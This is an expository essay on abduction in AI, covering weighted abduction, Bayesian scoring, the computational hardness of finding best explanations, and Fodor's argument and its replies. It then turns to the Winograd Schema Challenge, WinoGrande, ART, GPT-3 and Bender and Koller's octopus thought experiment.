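Jerry Hobbs and his colleagues at SRI, a Californian research institute, applied abduction to reading. They published a first account, *Interpretation as Abduction* (Hobbs, Stickel and colleagues, 1988), and a much longer one under the same title five years later (Hobbs, Stickel and colleagues, 1993). They held that interpreting a text means finding the minimal explanation of why it would be true. The computer tries to prove what the sentence states from what writer and reader both already know. It fills gaps in the proof with assumptions, each of which carries a penalty. The interpretation is the complete proof with the lowest total penalty.

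Bar-Hillel's sentence "The box was in the pen" can illustrate this with invented costs. John's toy box is already in the story, so "the box" adds no cost. There is no pen in the story, so the program has to assume one. Writing pens are common and cost 5 to assume, while playpens are rarer and cost 10. But the program also has rules that a thing must be smaller than whatever it is in, and that toy boxes are bigger than writing pens. To keep the writing pen, it would have to assume a gigantic one, at a further cost of 100. The playpen reading costs 10 and the writing-pen reading costs 105, so the program picks the playpen.

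Costs also pass backwards along rules. Suppose assuming a statement costs 10, and a rule derives it from two conditions, each with a weight of 0.6. Assuming either condition then costs 6, and assuming both costs 12, so the computer assumes the statement itself and leaves the details open. But if it can prove one condition from its stored knowledge, it only has to assume the other, at a cost of 6. This favors readings that connect the sentence to what the reader knows. Merging assumptions also lowers the total cost. If two sentences each require a box, one box can serve for both, which is how the computer decides that "the box" in the second sentence is the one John was looking for.

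Reading calls for less specific explanations than diagnosis does. A doctor wants to know which infection a patient has, not just that the patient is ill. A reader who learns that an animal is in the garden should assume only that there is an animal, not that it is a fox. *A Prolog-Like Inference System For Computing Minimum-Cost Abductive Explanations In Natural-Language Interpretation* proposed "least specific abduction" for this reason, along with a program that finds explanations and adds up their costs.

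Weighted abduction was a serious proposal for common-sense inference, of the kind Bar-Hillel had found missing in 1960. But it did not supply his "universal encyclopedia", so someone still had to write every rule about boxes and pens and choose its weights. It was also easier to use for working out why a sentence would be true than why someone said it. A computer that looks for the reason "The street's wet" would be true will conclude that it rained. The girl with the bicycle needs to know why her father said it, which would take a further set of rules about what fathers want.

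### Scoring hypotheses by probability

Probability theory gives the numbers a clear meaning. Each hypothesis gets a *prior*, which is its probability before the observation, and a *likelihood*, which is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true. Multiplying them gives a score, and dividing each score by the total of all the scores gives the *posterior*, the probability of the hypothesis after the observation. For hypotheses H₁ to Hₙ and evidence E, this is Bayes' theorem:

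P(Hᵢ | E) = P(Hᵢ) × P(E | Hᵢ) ÷ [P(H₁) × P(E | H₁) + … + P(Hₙ) × P(E | Hₙ)]

Suppose the woman at the window considers three possible causes of the wet street and treats each as the sole cause. A sprinkler gets a likelihood of only 0.5 because it may have watered just the lawn.

| Cause | Prior | Likelihood of a wet street | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.19 | 79% |
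| Sprinkler | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 21% |
| Burst pipe | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.0009 | 0.4% |

A burst pipe would explain the wet street almost as well as rain would, but it comes last because pipes seldom burst.

She looks round the corner and sees that the next street is dry. The chance of this is about 0.02 if it rained, and about 0.9 if the cause was a sprinkler or a burst pipe. She multiplies the earlier scores by these figures, assuming that the two streets' conditions are independent once the cause is fixed. This gives 0.0038 for rain, 0.045 for the sprinkler and 0.00081 for the pipe. The sprinkler's posterior rises to about 91%, rain's falls to about 8%, and the pipe's reaches nearly 2%. She can drop her first conclusion without any special rule for withdrawing conclusions.

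This is competent hypothesis selection, and a pocket calculator can do it. But the calculation covers only the hypotheses supplied to it. If a cleaning lorry wet the street and that hypothesis was not included, the woman will wrongly end up 91% confident that the sprinkler was on.

She can set aside some probability for a catch-all covering causes she hasn't thought of. The three priors add up to 0.301, which leaves 0.699 for mornings when none of the three acted alone. Suppose the street is wet on 2% of those mornings. The catch-all then has a score of about 0.014 and a posterior of 5.5%. If its likelihood for the dry street round the corner is also 0.9, its posterior rises to about 20%, and the sprinkler's is 72% instead of 91%. A program can use this rise as a sign that its list of causes may be inadequate. But the 2% was a guess, and even a high probability for the catch-all doesn't identify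 a specific cause, such as a lorry.

The same arithmetic offers one way to interpret the costs in weighted abduction. If the cost of an explanation is the negative logarithm of its score, adding costs is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, and the lowest-cost explanation is the most probable. With base-2 logarithms and the wet street as the only evidence, rain has a cost of 2.4, the sprinkler 4.3 and the burst pipe 10.1.

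Causes often act together and have causes of their own. In the 1980s the American computer scientist Judea Pearl developed belief networks for such cases. A network has a node for each variable, arrows running from causes to effects, and a probability for each value of a variable given the values of its direct causes. Given the observations, a program can look for the most probable combination of values for all the other variables. As Bylander and colleagues point out, this combination may include more than an explanation needs, because something can be probable without explaining any of the observations.

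### How hard the search can get

Belief networks make the problem precise, but it is still hard to solve. In 1991, Bylander and colleagues asked which abduction problems a computer can solve in a reasonable time as the number of hypotheses grows. They defined an abduction problem very generally, as a set of findings, a set of single hypotheses, and two functions. One function gives the findings that each combination of hypotheses would explain, and the other gives the plausibility of each combination. An explanation is a combination that accounts for all the findings and includes no unnecessary hypotheses. An explanation is best if no other is more plausible.

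One of their examples, retold here as a medical case, has four symptoms and five diseases:

| Disease | Plausibility | Symptoms it explains |
|---|---|---|
| A | highest | 1 |
| B | second | 1 and 2 |
| C | third | 2 and 3 |
| D | fourth | 2 and 4 |
| E | lowest | 3 and 4 |

Five diseases, A to E, can form 2⁵, or 32, combinations. Five of these combinations are explanations: ACD, ACE, ADE, BCD and BE. Suppose that, other things being equal, a doctor prefers fewer diseases and more plausible ones. ACD beats the other three-disease explanations. BE has fewer diseases than ACD but includes the least plausible one, so neither beats the other and both are best explanations.

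Checking 32 combinations is easy, but the number doubles with every disease added. At 60 diseases there are more than 10¹⁸ combinations, so a useful method must find the answer without checking them all. For some problems this is possible. A computer can start with all five diseases and go through them from least to most plausible, dropping each one if the remaining diseases still explain everything. It drops E, keeps D and C, drops B and keeps A, reaching ACD after five checks.

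This shortcut works only under restrictive conditions. Bylander and colleagues proved that many other cases are NP-hard. A fast method for solving every instance of an NP-hard problem would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems, in scheduling, logic and elsewhere, for which none is known. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

| Relation among the hypotheses | Finding any explanation | Finding a best explanation |
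|---|---|---|
| They never conflict, and no two are equally plausible | Fast | Fast |
| They never conflict, but some are equally plausible | Fast | NP-hard |
| Some pairs cannot be true together | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Some cancel the effects of others | NP-hard | NP-hard |

Incompatible pairs are common. For example, a switch can't be stuck on and stuck off at the same time. Cancelling is also common. One disease may raise the acidity of the blood and another lower it, so a patient with both can have a normal reading.

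The proof for incompatible pairs turns a known hard logic problem into an abduction problem. The logic problem is to find truth values that satisfy every condition in a long list, with conditions such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". The proof represents each letter by two incompatible hypotheses, one for "true" and one for "false", and each condition by a finding that any of the three corresponding hypotheses would explain. A set of compatible hypotheses that explains every finding then gives truth values that satisfy every condition, so a fast general method for abduction would also solve the logic problem quickly. The problem is hard because choosing "true" or "false" for one letter affects which choices will work for all the others.

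Even in the easy case, a computer that has found a best explanation may be unable to tell quickly whether there is another one just as good. Bylander and colleagues stressed that these results do not depend on how a programmer represents the knowledge or which algorithm the computer runs. A later paper on abduction in formal logic, *Propositional Abduction Is Almost Always Hard* (2005), classified problems by the kinds of statement the background theory may contain. If NP-hard problems have no fast solution, as is usually believed, a fast method exists only when every statement is extremely simple, such as that two things are both true or both false, or that exactly one of them is true.

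Yet programs for abduction did useful work. One, RED, identified antibodies in a patient's blood from how samples reacted in laboratory tests. Its task belongs to an NP-hard class of problems, because some antibodies are incompatible with each other. But the evidence usually ruled out most antibodies at the start, the laboratory had designed the tests to tell antibodies apart, and few patients had more than two or three. RED had difficulty only in rare cases where these conditions did not hold.

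Ruling out hypotheses early helps a great deal, because a program that reduces 1,000 hypotheses to 10 has only 1,024 combinations to consider. Other knowledge may not help, and learning about more incompatibilities between hypotheses can make the search harder. Bylander and colleagues concluded that general abduction has to settle for answers that are good enough. They suggested that one mark of intelligence may be "being able to act despite the lack of optimal solutions".

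These results apply equally to people, so they don't prove that machines can't do abduction. Unless the brain has some unknown physical means of solving NP-hard problems quickly, people can't find the best explanation every time either, and missed diagnoses and wrongful convictions suggest that they don't. Worst cases may also be rare in everyday life. If people do well because most real problems are easy, or because a rough answer will do, then machines can benefit from the same facts. Still, people seem able to ignore nearly every possible explanation without considering it, on any topic that comes up, while RED's designers had to supply this ability by hand.

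### Fodor's argument

The American philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that no computer of the usual kind could do this, and that nobody had any idea how the mind did it. Yet he had done more than almost anyone to develop the computational theory of mind, which holds that thinking is a kind of computation. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) he divided the mind into modules and central systems. Modules, which handle vision and the first stages of understanding speech, work quickly and have little access to the rest of what a person knows. For example, a familiar optical illusion makes two lines look unequal even to someone who has measured them and knows they are equal. Central systems form beliefs and make plans, and can draw on anything the person knows. Rey (2018) recalls in *Remembering Jerry Fodor and his work* that Fodor accepted computational accounts of modules but was sceptical of any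 such account of central thought.

He developed the case in *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000). In outline it runs:

1. When people look for the best explanation of something, any belief they hold may turn out to matter.
2. They also judge an explanation by how well it fits with everything else they believe, for example by whether it makes the whole simpler.
3. So abduction depends on properties of the whole set of beliefs.
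4. Each step of a classical computation responds only to the form of the symbols it is working on, which stays the same whatever other symbols the system contains.
5. So classical computation can't respond to the properties that abduction depends on.
6. So the computational theory of mind is wrong about abduction.

The wet street example fits the opening steps well. Suppose the woman remembers hearing on the radio yesterday that the town had banned sprinklers. The ban makes the sprinkler a much worse explanation, but no one listing facts about wet streets in advance would have thought to include the evening news. Next week the relevant fact may be a letter from the water company or a neighbour's holiday.

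*Fodor's Challenge to the Classical Computational Theory of Mind* (Ludwig and Schneider, 2008) quotes Fodor's own example of fit. The thought that there will be no wind tomorrow seriously complicates a plan to sail to Chicago, but makes no difference to a plan to fly, drive or walk there. The symbols that express the thought are the same in each case, so Fodor reasoned that how much the thought complicates a plan can't depend only on the form of those symbols.

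Other properties besides simplicity worried him too. Clarke's *The Mind Almost Works That Way* also lists relevance, strength and centrality. A belief is central if a person can't give it up without giving up many others. Someone who hears a strange noise in the attic will prefer an explanation that involves mice to one that requires a change in the laws of physics. But you can't tell how many other beliefs depend on a belief by looking at it on its own.

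Fodor was arguing about how the mind works, and his conclusion gives no timeline for AGI. But it implies that if people do abduction by some means other than classical computation, and abduction can't be done any other way, then classical programs will never do it, however fast computers become. Ludwig and Schneider note that he sometimes claims only to be pointing out a pattern of past failures. But they read his main argument as one about what is possible in principle, and such an argument can fail even if the pattern is real.

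### Replies to the argument

One weakness is the inference that local steps must give a local result. A clerk who reads a book one letter at a time, noting the longest word so far, ends up with the longest word in the book. That answer depends on the whole text, though each step involved only one letter and a short note. A computer can likewise add up the cost of a complete explanation or calculate the probability of a complete setting of a network. How much "no wind tomorrow" complicates a plan depends on the rest of the plan, which a program can also read.

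Ludwig and Schneider argue that Fodor's formal argument defeats itself, because his own definitions and assumptions show one of its premises to be false. Fodor defined the simplicity of a belief as whatever determines how much the belief complicates any theory someone adds it to. He then claimed that if simplicity were a fixed feature of the belief, the belief would have to complicate every theory by the same amount. This claim is hard to defend, because a fixed feature can have different effects in different contexts. A playing card has the same markings in every hand, yet it completes a winning hand for one player and is worthless to another. Ludwig and Schneider conclude that whether thinking depends on features that really do change with context is a question for experiment, and they consider it unlikely that it does.

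Fodor's reply has to be about time. A system could in principle examine all its beliefs together, but it would have to do so for every inference, and people have a great many beliefs. In *So How Does the Mind Work?* (2005), the psychologist Steven Pinker reports Fodor's warning that such a machine would have to take in implausibly large amounts of information at once, perhaps everything it knows. This makes the argument a claim about practicality, so it depends on which shortcuts exist and no longer covers every possible program.

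Pinker, whose book Fodor was criticising, also objected to Fodor's picture of a computer. Fodor had asked whether the mind is interestingly like a Turing machine, an imaginary device that reads and writes one symbol at a time on an endless tape. Turing invented it for a mathematical proof, and no one proposes it as a design for a brain. Pinker's notion of computation includes systems that do many things in parallel, work with continuous quantities or handle degrees of truth. He is right that we can learn little about computation in general from a poor design for a computer. But parallel hardware only speeds up the search, and a search that doubles with every added hypothesis soon becomes too large for any number of processors, so this reply is not enough on its own.

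Computational models of abduction are easier to defend if human abduction is less global than Fodor said. Pinker argued that Fodor had confused common sense with science. Scientists sometimes bring together facts from distant fields and prefer the theory that makes most sense of the whole, but they do it over generations, with written records and thousands of people correcting one another. Penzias and Wilson, for example, got their explanation from other people. If computational models only have to match what one person does in a few seconds, they may have much less to explain.

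People don't check each new belief against all the others. Even checking 100 statements for consistency can be a huge task. If they involve 100 separate yes-or-no questions, the obvious method has to consider up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of answers, which would take about 40,000 years at a billion billion combinations a second. People also hold inconsistent beliefs for decades without noticing. So step 2 of Fodor's argument describes an ideal that human reasoners fall far short of. Step 1 is harder to dismiss, because the woman at the window does remember the sprinkler ban in time.

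The French anthropologist Dan Sperber and the British linguist Deirdre Wilson offered an account of how this might happen. In their relevance theory, first published at length in 1986, information is more relevant the more useful conclusions it yields and the less effort it takes to process. A hearer considers interpretations in the order they come to mind and stops at the first that is relevant enough to have been worth saying. The girl with the bicycle already has her bicycle and the road in mind when she hears "The street's wet". A warning is the first reading that makes the remark worth her attention, so she doesn't go on to consider other meanings. Sperber and Wilson also thought that science was a poor model for Fodor to have chosen, because science can take years while understanding a remark takes a moment.

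This replaces an impossible search with a short one, but it works only if the right things come to mind first. Relevance theory describes that ordering without giving a procedure for producing it, so a programmer in 1990 who wanted to use the theory would still have had to decide what should come to mind when someone mentions a wet street.

Other critics denied that there is a single central system for Fodor's argument to apply to. According to *Modularity in cognition*, evolutionary psychologists proposed that many or most of the mind's systems are modular, including those behind reasoning, judgment and decision-making. On this view, which philosophers call massive modularity, a person has one system for reasoning about physical objects and another for reasoning about other people's intentions, and each has to search only its own kind of information. Clarke tried to show that massive modularity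 can accommodate abduction. The difficulty is that people combine topics freely, as in the case of a sprinkler, a radio announcement and a puddle. The British philosopher Peter Carruthers proposed in his *Author's Response* that ordinary language does some of the combining, because the language system can join the outputs of different modules into one sentence that other modules can then work on.

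Carruthers and others also appealed to heuristics, which are quick rules that ignore most of the available information. A mechanic might check the most common fault first and stop as soon as one fault explains the symptom. This takes very little time and is right often enough to be useful. Bylander and colleagues had reached much the same conclusion mathematically. But heuristics tend to work well only in certain settings, so a general reasoner would need many of them and a way to choose among them.

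Susan Schneider, in *Yes, it does*, separated two problems that are mixed together in Fodor's book. One concerns properties such as simplicity, which depend on how a thought interacts with a larger plan. The other is relevance, the broad version of the frame problem. The replies to Fodor deal with simplicity quite successfully, since a program that has both the thought and the plan can calculate how the thought affects the plan. They are less successful with relevance. By 2010 Fodor's critics had good reasons to think a computational solution was possible, and some ideas about what it might look like, but no program that could find the relevant fact whatever the subject. This supports the claim that the methods of the time were inadequate, but not the claim that computation itself is inadequate.

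### Whether the premise fits neural networks

Step 4 of Fodor's argument describes a system of sentence-like symbols, each of which keeps its form wherever it appears. Fodor required this because if the symbol for "no wind tomorrow" changed from one plan to the next, it would be hard to say that a person who changed plans still had the same thought, and psychologists could not state general laws about that thought's effects.

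Neural networks don't meet the condition. A network represents a word or sentence as a long list of numbers, and in the networks behind current language models those numbers depend on the surrounding text. At each stage of processing, the network adjusts the numbers for each word by mixing in information from other words, in proportions it calculates from the words themselves. After several stages, "no wind tomorrow" has different numbers in a passage about sailing to Chicago than in one about flying there. Later stages work on the adjusted numbers, so they can respond to the difference that Fodor said a symbol's form could not carry.

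Every operation in the hardware is still local. The computer multiplies and adds pairs of numbers, and a Turing machine could in principle do the same sums, though very slowly. So if a network of this kind does abduction well, local operations are enough, and Fodor was wrong to assume that whatever is true of each small step must be true of the representations those steps build up. If networks do abduction badly, the cause must be something other than the fixed symbols in step 4.

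Fodor knew about neural networks and thought even less of them than of classical programs. He argued that they lack the structure that lets people build new thoughts out of old parts, so that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. *Computational theories of mind, and Fodor's analysis of neural network behaviour* examined his claims about networks and found them inadequate. His argument about structure is also separate from his argument about abduction, since a network could have one failing without the other.

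His worry about relevance also applies to networks, in a different form. A language model can take account of every word in its input, but most of what it has learned is in the settings that training produced, and the program never searches those settings one fact at a time. The sprinkler ban will affect the answer only if training has made the right connections strong enough. Nobody has to write a rule for it, which removes the obstacle that stopped the programmers of the 1980s. But nothing in the design guarantees that the relevant fact will affect the answer, and the only way to find out how often it does is to test the model on cases it hasn't seen.

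## 2011 to 2020: tests of language understanding and the models that passed them

In 2011 the Canadian computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test of whether a program understands what it reads. It consists of sentences that come in pairs, and the best-known pair is:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

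"It" means the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second. Readers get both right and seldom notice the choice. They perform a small act of abduction by looking for the meaning of "it" that would explain why the trophy doesn't fit. Levesque called such pairs Winograd schemas, after a 1972 example by Terry Winograd, who wrote SHRDLU. In Winograd's example, the city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence in one version, and because "they" advocated violence in the other.

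### Why word statistics were not supposed to help

*The Winograd Schema Challenge*, a 2012 paper by Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, describes a test in which a program gets one sentence, picked at random, from each pair and chooses between two answers. Guessing gets about half of them right. Always picking the first noun, or relying on any other clue that both sentences share, also gets about half, because it gives the right answer for only one sentence of each pair. Only the word that changes between the two sentences can help, and the designers looked for words that reveal little about the answer by themselves.

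"The Winograd Schema Challenge" rejected pairs of questions that a program could answer from word statistics alone. In one rejected pair, a racing car zooms past a school bus because "it" was going so fast, or so slow. A program could get the first version right just from how often racing cars and speed are mentioned together, so the paper replaced the car with a delivery truck. In another pair, councillors refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared, or advocated, violence. The paper called it "wildly implausible" that any statistical property of "feared" and "advocated" would switch the answer. It described questions like this as Google-proof, meaning that access to a huge amount of text wouldn't help much, provided nobody had posted the answers online.

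They thought a program would need common-sense knowledge about space, time, emotions and social life to pass. The rules allowed any method, but they thought the most promising one was to write this knowledge down in a formal language and give the program procedures for reasoning with it. They stopped short of claiming that a program that passed would almost certainly be thinking in the full sense, and claimed only that it would be doing what we would call thinking in a person. The test therefore treated understanding as performance, and a pass would not settle whether the program had any inner grasp of meaning.

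### From guessing to 90%

The only Winograd Schema Challenge contest took place on 11 July 2016. Good schemas were slow to write. Ernest Davis, who wrote most of them, managed about three an hour. The first round therefore used 60 passages from existing writing, each with an ambiguous pronoun. In one passage of this type, Mama sits down beside Sarah, and "she" strokes "her" hair and lets the child weep. Before the contest, Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz (2016), in *Human tests of materials for the Winograd Schema Challenge 2016*, had tested a larger set of passages and schemas on 21 people, whose answers matched the intended ones 91% of the time. They then chose passages on which people agreed very reliably.

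Six systems competed, according to *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16*, a report by Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz. Their web page, *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, lists four contestants, so some presumably entered more than one system. The best system got 58%, or 35 of the 60. If every passage had two possible answers, random guessing would score at least that well about one time in eight. Nobody qualified for the second round, which would have used real Winograd schemas.

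Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, report that most of the other entrants had supplied their programs with only the knowledge needed for the published examples, which did not help with new ones. Programs based on logic had more trouble obtaining the right facts than reasoning from them. One such program solved 84.2% of the published schemas when people translated the sentences into logic and supplied the background knowledge by hand, but fewer than half when another program did the translating.

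Language models didn't need the translation. In 2018 Trieu Trinh and Quoc Le replaced the pronoun with each candidate in turn, giving "because the trophy is too big" and "because the suitcase is too big", and had language models calculate which version of the sentence was more probable. This method chose the right candidate in 63.7% of the 273 sentences in the standard collection. Other researchers then fine-tuned large models that had already learned from general text, training them a little further on examples of a particular task.

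| Year | System | Fine-tuned on pronoun problems? | Score on the 273 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Hand-written rules and web searches | No | 57.1% |
| 2018 | Trinh and Le's language models | No | 63.7% |
| 2019 | GPT-2 (OpenAI) | No | 70.7% |
| 2019 | BERT (Google) | Yes | 72.5% |
| 2019 | RoBERTa (Facebook) | Yes | 90.1% |
| 2020 | GPT-3 (OpenAI) | No | 88.3% |

People scored 92.1% on the test in one study and 96.5% in another. Every program failed it in 2016, but by the end of 2019 the best programs had little room left to improve.

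### Filtering out the easy questions

The 90.1% came from a project meant to show that such scores were misleading. In *WinoGrande*, Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) suspected that models were getting the right answers for the wrong reasons. People who write many questions tend to fall into habits without knowing it, and a neural network may pick up on these habits.

They paid crowd workers to write new pairs. Each worker had to use a word from a randomly chosen how-to article, which kept the topics varied, and the two sentences had to share at least 70% of their words. Three other workers checked every question. About 53,000 questions passed, and the researchers then filtered them as follows:

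1. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on 6,000 of the questions, discarded those, and used the model to turn each of the other 47,000 into a list of numbers.
2. They trained 64 very simple classifiers to guess the answers from these numbers. Each classifier learned from a different random 10,000 questions and then guessed the answers to the rest.
3. They deleted the 500 questions that the classifiers found easiest, as long as at least 75% of the guesses on each had been right.
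4. They repeated the second and third steps until a round found fewer than 500 questions to delete.

This left 12,282 questions. In one of the deleted pairs, a monkey loves playing with balls but ignores blocks because he finds "them" exciting in one version and dull in the other. A program can answer both by matching "exciting" with the thing the monkey loves and "dull" with the thing he ignores, without knowing anything about monkeys or toys. Many workers had written pairs with this structure.

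RoBERTa scored 79.1% on the filtered test, while people scored 94.0%. When the model could see only the words next to the blank, it did no better than guessing, so simple word association was not enough. But RoBERTa's score is low partly because the filter removes questions that are easy to answer from the model's numerical representations of text. The filter can't distinguish questions the model gets right through a superficial cue from those it gets right because it has learned something about the world.

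The gap didn't last. Sakaguchi and colleagues estimated, from how quickly scores rose with more training examples, that the models of 2019 would need more than 118,000 examples to match people. Researchers instead used a larger model and also trained it on other common-sense tasks, which soon raised the score to 91.3%. Later general-purpose models came close without fine-tuning. *WinoWhat* (2025) cites 87.5% for GPT-4 with a few examples in the prompt.

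Kocijan and colleagues also found many poor questions in the filtered set. In one, a waiter can't cover round tables with square tablecloths because the blank "were square", so the sentence contains its own answer. The filter also often removed only one sentence of a pair, and by their count 56% of the remaining questions had lost their twin. Without the twin, a rule such as picking the first noun may again do better than chance.

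### ART: choosing and writing explanations

Pronouns involve abduction only indirectly. ART, which Chandra Bhagavatula and colleagues published in 2020, was the first large test of abduction in everyday stories. Each item gives two observations, one earlier and one later, and asks what happened in between. An item of this type might read:

- Lena left a cake to cool by the open window.
- An hour later she was at the baker's, buying another.

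The program then chooses between two explanations, such as that the neighbour's dog got at the cake or that the neighbour's dog slept all afternoon. Either could be true, but only the first explains the trip to the baker's. This task tests hypothesis selection. A separate task tests hypothesis generation: the program is given only the observations and must write an explanation. The collection had more than 20,000 pairs of observations and about 200,000 explanations, and its makers used a filter like WinoGrande's to remove choices whose wording revealed the answer.

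The best model at release, a fine-tuned BERT, chose correctly 68.9% of the time, compared with 91.4% for people and 50% for guessing. The writing task was harder still for machines. Human judges accepted fewer than half of the best model's explanations but nearly all of those written by people. Models have since become much better at choosing, and several 2026 models scored around 90% on a sample of 50 items in *AbductionBench* by Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues (2026).

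The selection task is narrower than it looks because a person has already done the hard part, choosing two possibilities from everything that might happen to a cake in an hour and making sure that one of them was good. Van Fraassen's worry about the best of a bad lot therefore can't arise, and neither can Fodor's about finding the relevant fact among everything one knows. The writing task does raise Fodor's worry in a small way, since the program has to introduce the dog itself. But plausible explanations for small domestic events are common in the text that models learn from, so success at this task would still fall short of explaining something nobody has explained before.

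### GPT-3 and tasks described in the prompt

BERT and RoBERTa needed fine-tuning for each task, often on thousands of examples. A critic could fairly say that they had learned only to do pronoun puzzles. In May 2020 OpenAI described GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion adjustable settings, which did many tasks without task-specific training. The user wrote a few solved examples in the prompt, such as English words with their French translations, and then an unsolved one. The model continued the text, and the most natural continuation was usually an attempt at the answer. None of its settings changed. The same model could translate, answer trivia questions, do sums and use a made-up word in a sentence after reading its definition.

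GPT-3 scored 88.3% on the Winograd schemas with no examples and 77.7% on WinoGrande with some in the prompt. Fine-tuned models still did better on most tests, but nobody had built GPT-3 to resolve pronouns. It learned to do so by learning to predict text in general, which brings it closer to the "general" in artificial general intelligence.

It also made silly mistakes. Kocijan and colleagues mention that it failed on an example from a 1972 thesis about how children understand stories, the sort of problem researchers once tried to solve by writing out the necessary knowledge by hand.

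### Two readings of a passed test

Davis and Morgenstern helped design the Winograd Schema Challenge, and with three others they wrote the review that declared it defeated. The five conclude that the test was a poor substitute for what its designers wanted to measure, not that machines now have common sense. In a February 2011 email, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis that engineers would find clever ways to solve the puzzles without getting any closer to understanding.

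Critics have a reason to call every passed test flawed, so the evidence for this needs checking. Other researchers had found that 37 of the 273 sentences could be solved from word associations. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and someone has to get "it" repaired, and people repair roofs far more often than trees. But even if RoBERTa got all 37 right this way, its total of about 246 means that it also got about 209 of the other 236 right, or 89%. Word associations of this kind therefore explain almost none of its success.

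Leaked answers are a more serious problem. The designers had put the schemas on the web, and large models learn from the web. OpenAI found 132 of them in GPT-3's training data, though not in the format of the test. The model's score dropped by 2.6% on the questions that were not in its training data, so the leak probably helped a little.

The scoring was also generous. A program that ignores the word that differs between the two sentences of a pair will score 50%, because it gets one sentence right in each pair but never both. Yanai Elazar and colleagues argued in 2021 that lax scoring, leftover cues and leaked knowledge accounted for much of the apparent progress. When they corrected for these, the models they tested did significantly worse. Kocijan and colleagues acknowledge that this analysis covers fine-tuned models and not ones like GPT-3.

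Researchers also wrote correct and incorrect explanations for the answers to the schemas and tested whether models could tell them apart. Models that chose the right noun often failed to pick the right reason for it. A person who knows that "it" is the trophy can normally explain that big things don't fit into small ones. The models' failure suggests that models of the time had learned something narrower than the knowledge a person would use.

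However, training on WinoGrande also helped RoBERTa with a different kind of question. The COPA test asks which of two events is the more likely cause or effect of a third. RoBERTa scored 86.4% after fine-tuning on COPA alone and 90.6% after training on WinoGrande first. Tricks for solving pronoun puzzles should not have helped much on COPA, although Sakaguchi and colleagues warned that COPA might contain its own cues that give away the answers.

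The two readings are compatible. By 2020 models had acquired a real ability to resolve pronouns in short sentences, including many that seem to need knowledge of the world. The assumption that only a reasoner with general common sense could do this was wrong. The review acknowledges the mistake of supposing that a machine must solve a problem the same way people do. The schemas also covered only a small part of common sense and included hardly anything about what one person believes about another's beliefs.

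Anyone who treats a passed test as proof that understanding is solved repeats the designers' error. But in 2012 the designers also thought that their test was far beyond the state of the art and that hand-written knowledge was the most likely way to pass it. They knew the problem as well as anybody, yet seven years later a method they had expected less from scored nearly as well as people. Experts' beliefs about which tasks require an idea nobody has had yet are therefore weak evidence about how soon machines will do those tasks. Forecasters still used the schemas after that, and a high score on them became one condition in a well-known question about when general AI will arrive.

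### The octopus

Could a better test ever show that a model trained on text understands it? In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that such a model can't learn meaning, whatever it scores. They distinguish the form of language, which is the marks or sounds, from its meaning. They treat meaning as a relation between expressions and what people intend to communicate,

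M ⊆ E × I,

where E is the set of expressions and I the set of intents. To understand an expression is to recover the intent behind it. When the father in the doorway says "The street's wet", the girl understands him if she works out that he is warning her. Intents are usually about something outside language, such as a road or a bicycle. A model that sees only text sees members of E and never the things on the other side of the relation, so Bender and Koller hold that it has nothing to learn the relation from.

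The 2020 paper "Climbing towards NLU" describes a thought experiment in which two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it's good at spotting patterns, and after listening for a long time it can predict how one speaker will reply to the other. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering in that speaker's place.

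The octopus manages small talk well. When the islander describes a catapult she has invented for throwing coconuts, it gets away with congratulating her. Later a bear attacks her, and she urgently asks how to defend herself with some sticks she has. The octopus has never seen a bear or a stick and doesn't know what the words refer to, so it can't work out a useful answer. Bender and Koller expect the deception to end there.

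Searle assumes that the man in his room gives perfect answers, whereas Bender and Koller's octopus eventually gives a bad one. So Bender and Koller make a claim about meaning that no test score could refute, but they also make testable predictions about what a system trained only on text will fail to do.

Critics have mostly attacked the claim about meaning. One reply is that text contains more evidence about the world than the story allows. For example, a computer program on the web may include a line asserting that the square of 3 is 9, which pairs an expression with its value. William Merrill and colleagues proved in 2021 that a learner with access to enough assertions could reproduce the meanings of a language, provided that each expression means the same thing everywhere. They also proved that the task can become impossible for any algorithm if meanings vary with context, as the meaning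 of "it" does. These results support both sides, though the impossibility result may not matter for a learner that only has to be right most of the time.

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill replied in 2022 that meaning depends largely on how concepts relate to each other, and less on links to objects. People understand "Tuesday" or "prime number" without having anything to point at. If this is right, a model could have a good part of meaning, and researchers would have to examine its internal states to find out, because knowing that it learned from text doesn't settle the question. The argument works better for "prime number" than for "bear", since most people's idea of a bear comes partly from seeing one, if only in a picture.

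The predictions have mostly proved wrong. Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the words "Three plus five equals" and found that it couldn't finish the sum. They argued that the problem was beyond any pure language model, meaning one trained only on text. Models in 2026 do such sums easily, but many were also trained on images and people's ratings of their answers, so they aren't pure language models. The version of GPT-3 that OpenAI first described is a better test because it was trained only on text. Given a few examples in the prompt, it got every two-digit addition in OpenAI's test right, and about 80% of the three-digit ones. OpenAI searched the training data for the three-digit additions and found fewer than 1% of them, so the model had not simply memorised the answers. It did much worse with four and five digits, which suggests that it had learned only part of the method.

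The bear example is a less demanding test than Bender and Koller intended. Current chatbots respond to the islander's message with sensible advice about bears and sticks, but they were trained on a great deal of such advice, while the octopus had only two people's messages to learn from. Bender and Koller anticipated this point about the quantity of text. They answered that people keep having new things to say, so no amount of text will cover them all, and that memorised responses might earn high scores on tests without amounting to understanding. Their worry about unfamiliar situations is reasonable, and researchers can test for it. Bender and Koller can also maintain that GPT-3 adds numbers without knowing what a number is, but if they are right, the model still got the sums right despite that limit.

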